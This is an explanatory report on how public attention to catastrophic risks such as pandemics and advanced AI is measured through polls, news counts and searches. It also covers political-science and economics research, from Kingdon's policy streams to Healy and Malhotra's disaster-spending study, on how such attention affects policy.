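# Public attention to catastrophic risks and its effect on policy: AI and pandemics

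## What is public salience, and how is it measured?

Public salience is the weight people give an issue when they think about politics or decide how to vote. An issue has high salience when many people raise it without prompting, follow the news about it and judge politicians by it. When an issue has low salience, most people can still answer a pollster's questions about it, but they seldom think about it otherwise.

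Every political subject, from taxes to abortion, has some degree of salience. Catastrophic risks are an awkward case because preparing for them means spending money or giving up freedom now to protect against something most voters have never seen. These are risks of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse, usually with little or no precedent. Pandemics are the familiar example, and many researchers include advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that AI systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. Preparedness means the spending and rules that governments put in place before a disaster to prevent it or limit its harm. Examples include vaccine stockpiles, disease surveillance, and laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

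Public attention might supply the missing political will, but it can also cause polarisation or backlash. Polarisation happens when the supporters or politicians of rival parties move towards opposed positions on an issue. Nobody has to organise it; voters can drift apart over vaccines, for example, on their own. Backlash is organised opposition that a policy or campaign provokes. Opponents file lawsuits, fund candidates and write bills, which may undo the policy or block later ones.

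### Having a view, taking a side, and caring

Poll reports often fail to distinguish whether people have an opinion on an issue, which side they take, and how much the issue matters to them. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely US voters in September 2026, illustrates the difference. Only 2% were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but many had no opinion on his handling of AI policy, with 29% of all respondents and 42% of Republicans unsure.

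When the pollster asked those same voters what they prioritised in AI, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) similarly found that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed early in the year thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all took that view.

Neither result measures how much weight people give the issue. A voter can readily answer "safety" without considering AI when voting, and someone who worries a lot about AI may have no idea whether licensing or lawsuits would help. Which side people favor also depends on the question. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let China take the lead. Of those surveyed, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation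 and 23% were not sure. The two polls asked different things, so the gap between 76% and 43% is not a contradiction, but it is a reason not to treat a lopsided result as settled conviction.

### The open question

The oldest measure of salience is a question Gallup asks Americans: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. According to Gallup's report on its April 2020 poll, the series began in 1939 and has been monthly since 2001. For the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The response percentages added up to 133 because respondents could name more than one problem.

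The question's advantage is that it doesn't suggest an issue to respondents. But because it asks for a *problem*, people leave out issues they think are vital but well handled. Most people also name only one or two things, so concern about one issue can crowd out mentions of others. In July 2026, the government and poor leadership accounted for 28% of answers. This is partly peculiar to the United States. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that when Gallup asked a similar open question in 107 countries in 2025, only eight countries besides the United States ranked politics first.

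The share of people who name an issue depends partly on how many answers a poll allows. In December 2025 AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, asked 1,146 adults to name up to five issues that the government should work on in the coming year. About seven in ten mentioned at least one economic issue, according to AP-NORC's *2026*, compared with 35% in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for the same month. The difference was sharper for the environment. In the AP-NORC poll, 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans named it, whereas in Gallup's monthly polls from January to July 2026 no more than 1% of all adults did. The two organisations also worded their questions differently, so the number of answers allowed cannot explain the whole gap, though it surely explains much of it.

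### Lists, ratings, headlines and searches

A second way to measure salience is to ask people to choose from a list. Quinnipiac University (2025) gave voters ten issues and asked which was the most urgent. Lists make answers easy to compare and capture issues that people care about but forget to mention. However, respondents can only choose issues that the pollster thought to include. In late April 2020, with much of the country under stay-at-home orders, Ipsos (2020) reported that the economy and jobs, together with healthcare, were the biggest issues on Americans' minds. In Gallup's open question that month, 45% named the coronavirus, 9% the economy or jobs, and 6% healthcare. The most likely explanation is that respondents choosing among standing categories put the pandemic under the nearest one, which split concern about it between the economy and healthcare.

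Pollsters can also name one issue and ask how important it is. This method produces the highest figures but the least information about priorities, because respondents can call every issue "very important". Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate the importance of ten issues to the next congressional vote. The economy ranked highest, with 81% calling it very important, and climate change ranked lowest, with 42%. By contrast, 1% or less name the environment unprompted when Gallup polls them. Both figures can be accurate, because large numbers of people sincerely think climate change is important but hardly any think of it first.

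Ratings of AI are just as high. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters found it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% found it very urgent. An advocate who quotes the combined 77% and an opponent who quotes Gallup's 1% are both citing real polls. The rating works well for tracking one issue over time or comparing groups of people on the same issue, provided the wording stays the same.

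Researchers can also measure salience without a survey, by counting news stories. They pick a set of newspapers or broadcasters, count the stories each month that contain certain words, and usually divide by the total number of stories those outlets ran. The method works for any subject and can cover decades before the first polls on it. But it measures editors' choices, and editors may run a story for weeks after readers have lost interest, or ignore something readers talk about daily. The search words can also be too broad. A count of stories containing "AI" will include chipmakers' earnings and reviews of new phones along with anything about safety.

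Web searches come closer to the public's own behaviour. Google Trends, a free tool, scores searches from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest point in the period and place the user chooses. Its daily figures can show interest jumping within hours of an event. But a score of 100 may represent thousands of searches or millions, so peaks on separate charts are not comparable. People also search for what they do not know, which makes searches an imperfect measure of worry. Someone anxious about rent has little reason to look up "rent", while in a new epidemic people may look up the symptoms once and then stop, though they may be just as afraid. Searches about AI are even harder to interpret, because most people who type a chatbot's name want to use it.

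### The coronavirus in Gallup's open question

Gallup's coronavirus readings are the clearest record of how salience changes when a catastrophe happens. The spring 2020 figures come from Gallup's report on its April poll. UPI (2020) reported the summer readings, and Gallup (2021) reported those for March and April 2021. The February and July 2021 figures are in *Fewer Americans Cite COVID-19 As Most Important Problem* (2021).

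| Gallup poll | Adults naming the coronavirus |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| Early June 2020 | 20% |
| July 2020 | 30% |
| August 2020 | 35% |
| February 2021 | 26% |
| March 2021 | 25% |
| April 2021 | 20% |
| July 2021 | 8% |

The April 2020 peak was one of the highest Gallup had recorded for any issue in two decades. Terrorism was at 46% a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and only the economy, at 58% in November 2008, was clearly higher.

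Within two months of the peak, the share of respondents naming the coronavirus had fallen by more than half, although the virus had not eased to match and American deaths had just passed 100,000. After the police killing of George Floyd in late May, concern about race relations rose, and roughly a fifth of respondents named it in June. By August that share had halved, mentions of economic trouble had dropped too, and the coronavirus was back at 35%. Many Americans had found another problem more pressing in June, so treating that month's figure as a measure of fear would wrongly suggest that they had relaxed about the virus.

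The decline in 2021 is easier to tie to the disease itself. Vaccination was under way, states were lifting restrictions, and Gallup found people less worried about catching the virus than at any time since the pandemic began. By April 2021, salience also differed by party, with 27% of Democrats and Democratic leaners naming the coronavirus, compared with 13% of Republicans and Republican leaners. A national average hides this difference, which is separate from any disagreement over masks or mandates.

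The July 2021 reading was the first since the start of the pandemic in which the coronavirus was not among the top two problems. Five years later it had almost disappeared. The "Cancer/diseases/viruses" category in Gallup's 2026 table stayed below half a percent in every month from January to July, with no mentions in March and April.

### AI in the same question, and in the polls of autumn 2026

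Gallup's table has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which stood at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and below 0.5% in the other months from January to July. In a sample of 1,200, half a percent is six people, so a handful of respondents could account for the increase to 1%. Two consecutive months at that level are only weak evidence of a rise.

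The figure probably misses some people who have AI in mind. A man who expects software to take his job may say "unemployment", and a woman whose electricity bill has gone up since a data centre opened nearby may say "cost of living". But this error has a rough upper limit. In July, 1% named unemployment or jobs and 4% gave non-economic answers that fitted no category. Even if all of those answers and everything in the technology category were about AI, the total would be below 6%. Only the cost-of-living category, at 11%, could include many more, and AI seems unlikely to be behind much of that.

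The word "problem" does not explain the result either. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults and asked a different open question, about the one issue voters wanted candidates to discuss. Among registered voters, 4% each named taxes, foreign policy and Trump. Pew did not list AI among the answers given by at least 4%.

More people select AI when a survey prompts them with issues, though it still ranks below other concerns. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults between October 8 and 12, less than a month before the midterm elections, which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These shares add up to more than 330%, so respondents picked at least three issues on average.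 A third of the public can therefore include AI on such a list while almost nobody puts it first. Exit polls are closer to the voting decision because they ask people what mattered as they leave the polling station.

Demand for regulation was broad in the same weeks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and that 54% thought the same of Congress. A Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks earlier found that 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

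*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, described a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues that people cared about, even though half of them thought AI was moving too fast. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress, commissioned the survey. Given that history, the sponsor had a strong reason to want AI to look like a pressing issue, which makes AI's last-place ranking more believable than the other findings.

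Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, accepted the low ranking, saying that AI was an important consideration but was not most Americans' top issue and should not be. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), an account of the October poll in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, includes his remark. It also reports that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

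That split makes every figure for "AI" as an issue harder to interpret. In an AP-NORC poll published the same week, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will affect their vote may be thinking of a job, a power bill or the end of human control, and only the last is a catastrophic risk. That risk is presumably less salient than AI as a whole, but none of these polls measured its salience separately.

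## How does public attention change policy?

Public attention affects law mainly through the agenda, the set of issues officials are seriously working on at a given time. Parliaments sit for a limited number of days and ministers can read only so many briefings, so most problems wait, including ones nobody disputes. When people start to notice an issue, officials may take it up sooner. Whether they then pass anything, and whether it is what the public had in mind, also depends on many other factors. Governments sometimes act on risks hardly any voters think about, and sometimes do nothing about risks most voters say worry them.

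### How an issue gets its turn

The best-known account is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He built on a 1972 model of organisations as a "garbage can", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably, so a solution may exist before anyone has a problem for it.

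Kingdon described policymaking in terms of three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with, perhaps because of an alarming statistic or an accident. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and campaigners work on proposals, often for years and with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass.

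Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider policy options from scratch, so people may need to produce solutions in advance, and even then most opportunities to adopt them pass unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Suppose a health official has drafted a plan to stockpile masks and nobody has read it for six years. Then an outbreak abroad fills the news, and a new minister wants to look active. The official submits the plan and it passes within a month. Without the draft, the minister would have had to commission one, and the newspapers might have moved on to something else before it was ready.

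An open policy window also does not settle how the problem is defined. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as a tool for ambiguous conditions, in which the same problem can be understood in more than one way. An outbreak can be seen as a failure of border control, hospital funding or laboratory safety, and each interpretation favours a different proposal.

*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) criticizes most scholars for applying the framework superficially, without explaining the metaphor or connecting its concepts to their results. The framework is also loose enough to be hard to disprove. Researchers usually identify a window after a law has passed, and when no law passes, they can say either that the window never opened or that nobody used it. This makes the framework more useful as a checklist than for forecasting.

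Accidents and disasters are the most obvious way for a problem to move ahead of others on the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rary, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at practically the same time. The timing matters because an agency can prepare its explanation of a slowly worsening trend before anyone asks for one, but it has no such head start when a tanker runs aground.

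Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effects in Congress differed and depended heavily on whether an organised group used them to press for change. Engineers and seismologists pushed for research and building standards after earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group and mostly prompted discussion of relief. Earlier debate can also help a disaster lead to legislation. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

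Pandemics fit Birkland's definition awkwardly. An outbreak may take weeks to look like a crisis and then last for years, and health officials often know about it well before the public does. Birkland and three colleagues addressed this problem in a 2021 article on what they called long-duration crises. A catastrophe that has not happened fits even less well, because the only events to point to are small incidents and near misses. The definition covers events that reveal the possibility of greater harm, so these can count, but someone has to persuade people that a small incident is a sign of a large danger, whereas the harm in a flooded town is obvious.

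### Long quiet periods and short bursts

Most policies hardly change from year to year, but a few change a great deal at once. In the early 1990s, Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain both patterns with one theory, punctuated equilibrium, because earlier scholars had tended to treat "peaceful incrementalism and jarring change" as unrelated. With later collaborators, they tracked attention to American policy issues over about fifty years.

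When a subject gets little public attention, it is handled by a small group of agency staff, companies and legislators on the relevant committee, who share a favourable view of it. Critics who lose within that group look for another place to be heard, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. If one of them takes up the complaint, reporters cover it, the coverage interests other politicians, and their hearings produce more coverage. Attention keeps building this way for a while, so policy can change suddenly even when the underlying problem has grown slowly. Afterwards a new group forms around the new rules, and public attention fades again.

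Civilian nuclear power, one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases, is encouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate a danger early. American press coverage had turned critical, regulators had tightened their demands, and orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But growth in electricity demand had slowed and construction costs had risen over the same years, so public alarm was only part of the cause. Americans had also seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, so they could picture the danger more easily than they can with most new technologies.

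What happens to the public's interest during and after such a burst was the subject of an essay by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that attention to most American domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with whether conditions are getting better or worse. It has five stages:

1. Before the public notices, conditions are bad and some experts are already alarmed. They are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
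2. A dramatic event or series of events causes alarm, together with great confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, in money and in things that many of them enjoy.
4. Interest declines, because some people are discouraged, some would rather not think about it, and some are bored. Another issue is usually causing fresh alarm by now.
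5. The problem settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because government may have set up agencies and programmes while interest was high. Downs thought that these almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration created for its "War on Poverty" and which was still running in 1972. This example held up only partly. Congress replaced the office within three years and the successor agency closed in 1981, though some of the programmes, including Head Start for young children, still exist.

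Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. A problem is likely to do so when only a minority suffers from it (usually less than 15% of the population, in his examples), when the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. A pandemic in progress does not meet the first condition, since nearly everyone is at risk or living under restrictions. Preparing for the next one meets all three, because between outbreaks nobody is ill with the new disease, the money saved on stockpiles goes to things people use, and a store of masks is not exciting to watch.

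Downs offered examples but no measurements, so his cycle is a hypothesis about how attention usually rises and falls. Gallup's coronavirus readings only roughly fit it. Mentions of the virus dropped when a new issue gained attention in June 2020, as Downs would have expected, but they recovered over the summer as the epidemic worsened. Attention can apparently return when conditions are bad enough and affect people directly enough.

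### Who gains from a larger audience

Attention also changes who takes part. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight with a crowd around it. Because the bystanders far outnumber the fighters, the outcome depends on whether they join in and on which side. The side losing a private dispute therefore has reason to involve the public, which the winning side wants to prevent. For example, a residents' group ignored by a chemical company will go to the newspapers, while the company would rather discuss the matter privately with the inspector.

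Seeking public attention is risky for advocates because people bring their existing opinions and loyalties to the issue. Those who had never considered a safety rule may judge it by which party supports it. An advocate who was getting half of what she wanted from a sympathetic committee can end up with nothing once the whole legislature takes an interest.

Pepper Culpepper applied a similar idea to companies in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Quiet politics is policymaking on issues that few voters follow, where organised interests and experts have the most influence. Culpepper's main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide whether an outside bidder can buy a company against its managers' wishes, so managers care about them intensely. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.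 They knew the subject better than politicians did, sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and supplied journalists with much of their information.

Executive pay was different because voters could understand a chief executive's salary and many resented it, so a politician who defied the managers could expect some reward. Lobbying and expertise help business less when politicians can win votes by opposing it.

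However, comparing pay, a salient issue, with takeover law, an obscure one, does not isolate the effect of salience, because pay is also simpler and therefore easier to legislate about without the industry's help. Officials may depend on companies when a subject is technical, even if voters are watching, and rules for AI developers or high-security laboratories are among the most technical kinds of regulation. Insiders also do not always want weaker rules. Epidemiologists and civil servants have influence in quiet politics too, and they often want more preparedness than voters would ask for. Some supporters of AI safety rules prefer to avoid publicity for similar reasons.

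### The public as a thermostat

None of these accounts gives much of a role to what government has already done. Christopher Wlezien added it in a 1995 article that compared the public to a thermostat, and he and Stuart Soroka developed the idea in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), with data on spending and opinion from the United States, Britain and Canada. In its simplest form the model begins with

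R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy the public wants and P is the amount it has. The difference, R, is the public's relative preference. When R is positive people want more, and when it is negative they want less. Policy then changes over the next period by

g × R

where g is the strength of the government's response. Officials take more notice of opinion on issues that voters care about, so g grows with salience.

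A hypothetical country rates the strictness of its laboratory safety rules from 0 to 100. The public wants 60 and the rules are at 40, so the gap, R, is 20. If hardly anyone is paying attention, g might be 0.1, and the rules tighten by 2 points in the first year. If laboratory safety is on the front pages, g might be 0.4, and they tighten by 8 points. Each change narrows the gap, so later changes are smaller.

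| | Rules when g = 0.1 | Rules when g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| After one year | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| After two years | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| After three years | 45.4 | 55.7 |

The public wants the same policy in both columns. After three years at high salience, the government has closed more than three-quarters of the gap between its policy and what the public wants, compared with about a quarter at low salience.

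With these values, policy gradually approaches 60 but never passes it. Real legislatures, though, change policy in occasional large steps, as punctuated equilibrium would suggest. If a laboratory accident leads parliament to pass all its shelved proposals at once, the rules might jump from 40 to 70. R is then 60 − 70, or −10. People who told pollsters last year that the rules were too weak will say this year that they are too strict, even though they still want the same level of regulation. This is the thermostatic response, the public's tendency to want less of a policy once government has supplied more of it, and more once government has supplied less.

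The speed of the correction also depends on g. The rules loosen by 4 points in the following year, to 66, if the issue is still salient, but by only 1 point if attention has faded and g is back at 0.1. A rule that goes too far during a scare may therefore remain in force for a long time, unless someone with a strong interest in removing it works to repeal it while the public is paying little attention.

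R can also turn negative because P* falls. If the rules had reached 55.7 and the public, no longer frightened, wanted only 45, R would be −10.7. A poll that asks whether government is doing too much or too little cannot distinguish this from overshooting, because it shows only whether people think policy is above or below the level they prefer. Most respondents in the Annenberg poll thought government had done too little to regulate AI, so their R was positive, but the poll could not show how large the gap was or how much regulation would satisfy them.

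Wlezien and Soroka's data are mostly about budgets, which suit the thermostatic model because spending goes up or down every year and pollsters ask whether people want more or less of it. A safety rule is harder to place on a single scale. The model also requires the public to notice what government has done, and few people know how many ventilators their government has in storage or what an AI developer must report to it. On such measures, people respond to what they imagine the policy to be. The full model includes a term for the party in office, because left- and right-wing governments make different choices when public opinion is the same.

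### Storms, shootings and the evening news

It is difficult to test whether attention causes policy because serious problems, such as the worst earthquakes, attract both news coverage and aid. A government that plans to act may also tip off reporters beforehand. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) addressed this by looking for things that keep a disaster off television but are unrelated to its severity.

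Two storms in India illustrate how news coverage can affect disaster aid. The first killed about 250 people when there was little other news. The American networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the ambassador did not declare a disaster.

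Eisensee and Strömberg extended the comparison to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth of them, and network news covered roughly a tenth. They measured competing news by the dates of the Olympic Games and by the minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three items in the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure was detectably related to the number of people killed or affected. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at an ordinary time.

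The effect of coverage depends on the kind of disaster. It makes no difference for some disasters because they are so large that relief is certain, and for many others because they are so small that no broadcast would bring it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg thought coverage was unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than 16 percentage points on average. For borderline disasters, which make the news only on a slow day, they estimated an increase of 68 points, with a standard error of 25 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 20.

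To test whether the big stories had distracted officials themselves, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the most politically charged Olympics and, separately, the periods with the heaviest news. The estimated effect of coverage on relief barely changed. They could not determine why officials responded to coverage. Voters may have lobbied for help, but officials could also have responded without any public action, because politicians wanted good publicity or an ambassador took the broadcast as a sign that Americans cared.

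The decision in the study was also easy. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and until 2002 the declaration let the mission spend no more than $25,000 before other officials decided whether to send more. No legislature had to vote and no industry objected. The study also looked at relief, which voters may reward differently from prevention, and its data cannot include hazards that have not struck. Even among real disasters, the networks neglected the slow ones, covering around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics. A warning about a future epidemic would presumably get even less coverage than an epidemic already killing people, and less still when it competes with an event such as the Olympics.

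### When majorities get their way

Evidence on ordinary legislation comes from the American states, where fifty governments face many of the same questions. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in every state for 39 policies, on subjects from abortion to health care. National polls include too few people from small states such as Wyoming and Vermont to estimate opinion there reliably, so they first estimated how opinion varied with age, race, education and place, and then weighted the results to match each state's population.

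State policy agreed with the majority only about half the time, which is about what chance would produce for yes-or-no policies. Yet states where a policy was more popular were clearly more likely to have it. Both findings can be true. If a measure has 55% support in some states and 75% in others, and only the states with 75% support adopt it, then policy follows opinion even though the majority in the other states doesn't get what it wants.

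Salience was among the strongest influences on how often state policy matched majority opinion. The two matched more often on issues that the press covered heavily. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven health and immigration policies, found that the mismatch between policy and opinion on these issues had shrunk somewhat. It also found that states were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was large.

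This is weaker evidence of causation than the disaster relief study. Newspapers cover issues that politicians are already fighting over, so coverage may follow legislative action as well as prompt it. Opinion estimates also contain errors, so a state with 51% support may be counted as opposed. Matsusaka (2024) avoided the polling problem by using referendum results. He compared 4,094 votes by legislators with the results in their districts, covering 32 laws in nine states that citizens had forced to a referendum by petition. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. This figure doesn't contradict the lower one, because it covers only laws whose opponents had collected thousands of signatures, and it measures individual legislators' votes rather than state policy.

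Lax and Phillips's results from the states suggest that when few voters think about an issue, a large majority in polls, such as the one for stricter AI rules, is a poor guide to what a legislature will do. The results are less useful for predicting how much would change if voters started paying attention to a risk that has not yet produced a disaster, because Lax and Phillips studied mostly familiar policies on which voters had long had opinions.

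### More gun bills, and looser gun laws

Public attention can also strengthen the opponents of those who sought it. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin 2019; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020) examined 20,409 gun bills proposed in American states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It compared states before and after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. The study counted shootings that killed at least four people other than the attacker, excluding those related to gangs or other crime and most killings within families.

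Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths in the period studied, but a single one led to 15% more firearm bills in that state over the next year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. One death in a mass shooting had roughly the same effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in separate gun homicides. Each additional hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news was associated with a further 13% increase, although Luca and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the number of deaths that prompted it.

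Bills take little effort to introduce, and the enacted laws followed a different pattern. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Where Democrats had control, the number of laws did not change significantly in either direction. Across all states taken together, the number of laws that tightened restrictions did not increase significantly. Legislatures of both parties tightened the law only after shootings with ten or more deaths, and that finding is based on just 11 cases.

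Republican legislators justified what they did by arguing that armed citizens and teachers could stop an attacker. Their side was also better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and opponents of gun control were more likely to write letters and give money. As Kingdon described, a proposal that its supporters had long wanted was ready when the policy window opened, but it was the opposite of what many people watching the news were calling for.

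Local voters do not seem to have been asking for looser gun laws. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties that had a mass shooting, with similar results when it compared successful attacks with failed ones. But most of the legislators who passed the new laws were elected by voters elsewhere in the state.

It is less certain whether the laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions than the rest of these results. Luca and colleagues paid people to read summaries of each law and classify it, but two readers agreed only 52% of the time, so the analysis of direction uses just 37% of the laws. The study also measures a shooting's effect as the difference between the affected state and the others, so it would miss a reaction shared by the whole country. The relative organisation of gun-control groups and their opponents has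 also changed since 2014. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control groups to have specific policies ready each time public attention rose, which earlier groups could not do. By then, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun laws.

The parties had entrenched positions on gun policy, and both sides had experienced lobbies, well before the first shooting in the data. Where a risk is new and the parties have not yet taken positions, knowing which party is in power may be less useful for predicting what a legislature will do, and the proposals that are already prepared may matter more. Mass shootings also recur, so each side can learn from the last one. Luca and colleagues studied 169 of them, whereas a catastrophic risk may produce only one event, or none before the rules have to be in place.

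## Why does attention after a disaster favour relief over preparedness?

When a disaster fills the news, the easiest way for a government to respond is with relief, meaning spending to help the people the disaster has hurt. Relief goes to people who know they have received it, such as a farmer who gets a cheque after losing his crop. Reporters film the trucks arriving, and the president who approved the money is often still in office at the next election. The benefits of preparedness are harder to see, and they may come after the official who approved the spending has retired. If a levee holds, the town behind it looks the same as it did the day before, and nobody can see how deep the water would have been otherwise.

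A politician seeking re-election may therefore gain more from repairing the damage from the last disaster than from preventing the next one, even while voters are paying attention. This depends on what voters reward, which researchers have tested against election results.

### Relief, preparedness and votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on the country's 3,141 counties except those in Alaska, which does not report results by county. They used a Census Bureau record of federal spending on each programme in each county, and sorted the programmes into relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood-control works and hurricane planning. They took data on property and crop damage from a separate database.

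From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The table gives spending per person over the three fiscal years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out firefighting grants, most of which were a response to terrorism.

| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
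|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra then estimated how the vote share of the president's party varied with disaster damage, relief spending and preparedness spending, controlling for the party's share at the previous election. They compared each county with itself across elections and removed the effects of anything that hit the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. Because a few counties received very large sums, they measured spending as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

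The coefficient on relief was 0.454. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party would gain

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

At that rate, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of its plausible range, about 0.07, is far below the coefficient on relief.

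Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, but relief that went to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won no detectable votes. This may be part of the reason preparedness spending wins none either, since almost all of it pays for things people share. Only 0.4% of it went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that kind of preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested other explanations. If voters were crediting the wrong president, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before an election should have counted for more than earlier spending, but it counted about the same. Voters also rewarded larger projects no more than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.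 This is a serious gap because spending of about a dollar per person over three years is easy to miss.

The estimate for relief could also be biased, because presidents influence where the money goes. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. The model adjusts for the previous vote, but if presidents also sent money to places where their party was already gaining, the estimate would overstate relief's effect on the vote.

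### How $1 becomes $15

Healy and Malhotra's most quoted figure is that $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in future damage avoided. They reached it in two stages, starting with how damage in a county changed after preparedness spending there:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
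3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the 1% increase cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided in a single cycle for each dollar spent.

The second stage adds up the savings in later cycles. A levee keeps working after four years, but it wears out, and money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, or about 26% and 17% over a four-year cycle. The total is then

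$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1),

or a little over $15.

The result is sensitive to these inputs. If preparedness wore out at 12% a year, the total would be about $9. The 0.105 estimate is also uncertain, and its standard error of 0.042 implies a total between roughly $3 and $28. Preparedness is still a very good investment across most of that range, but there is little reason to treat 15 as a precise multiplier.

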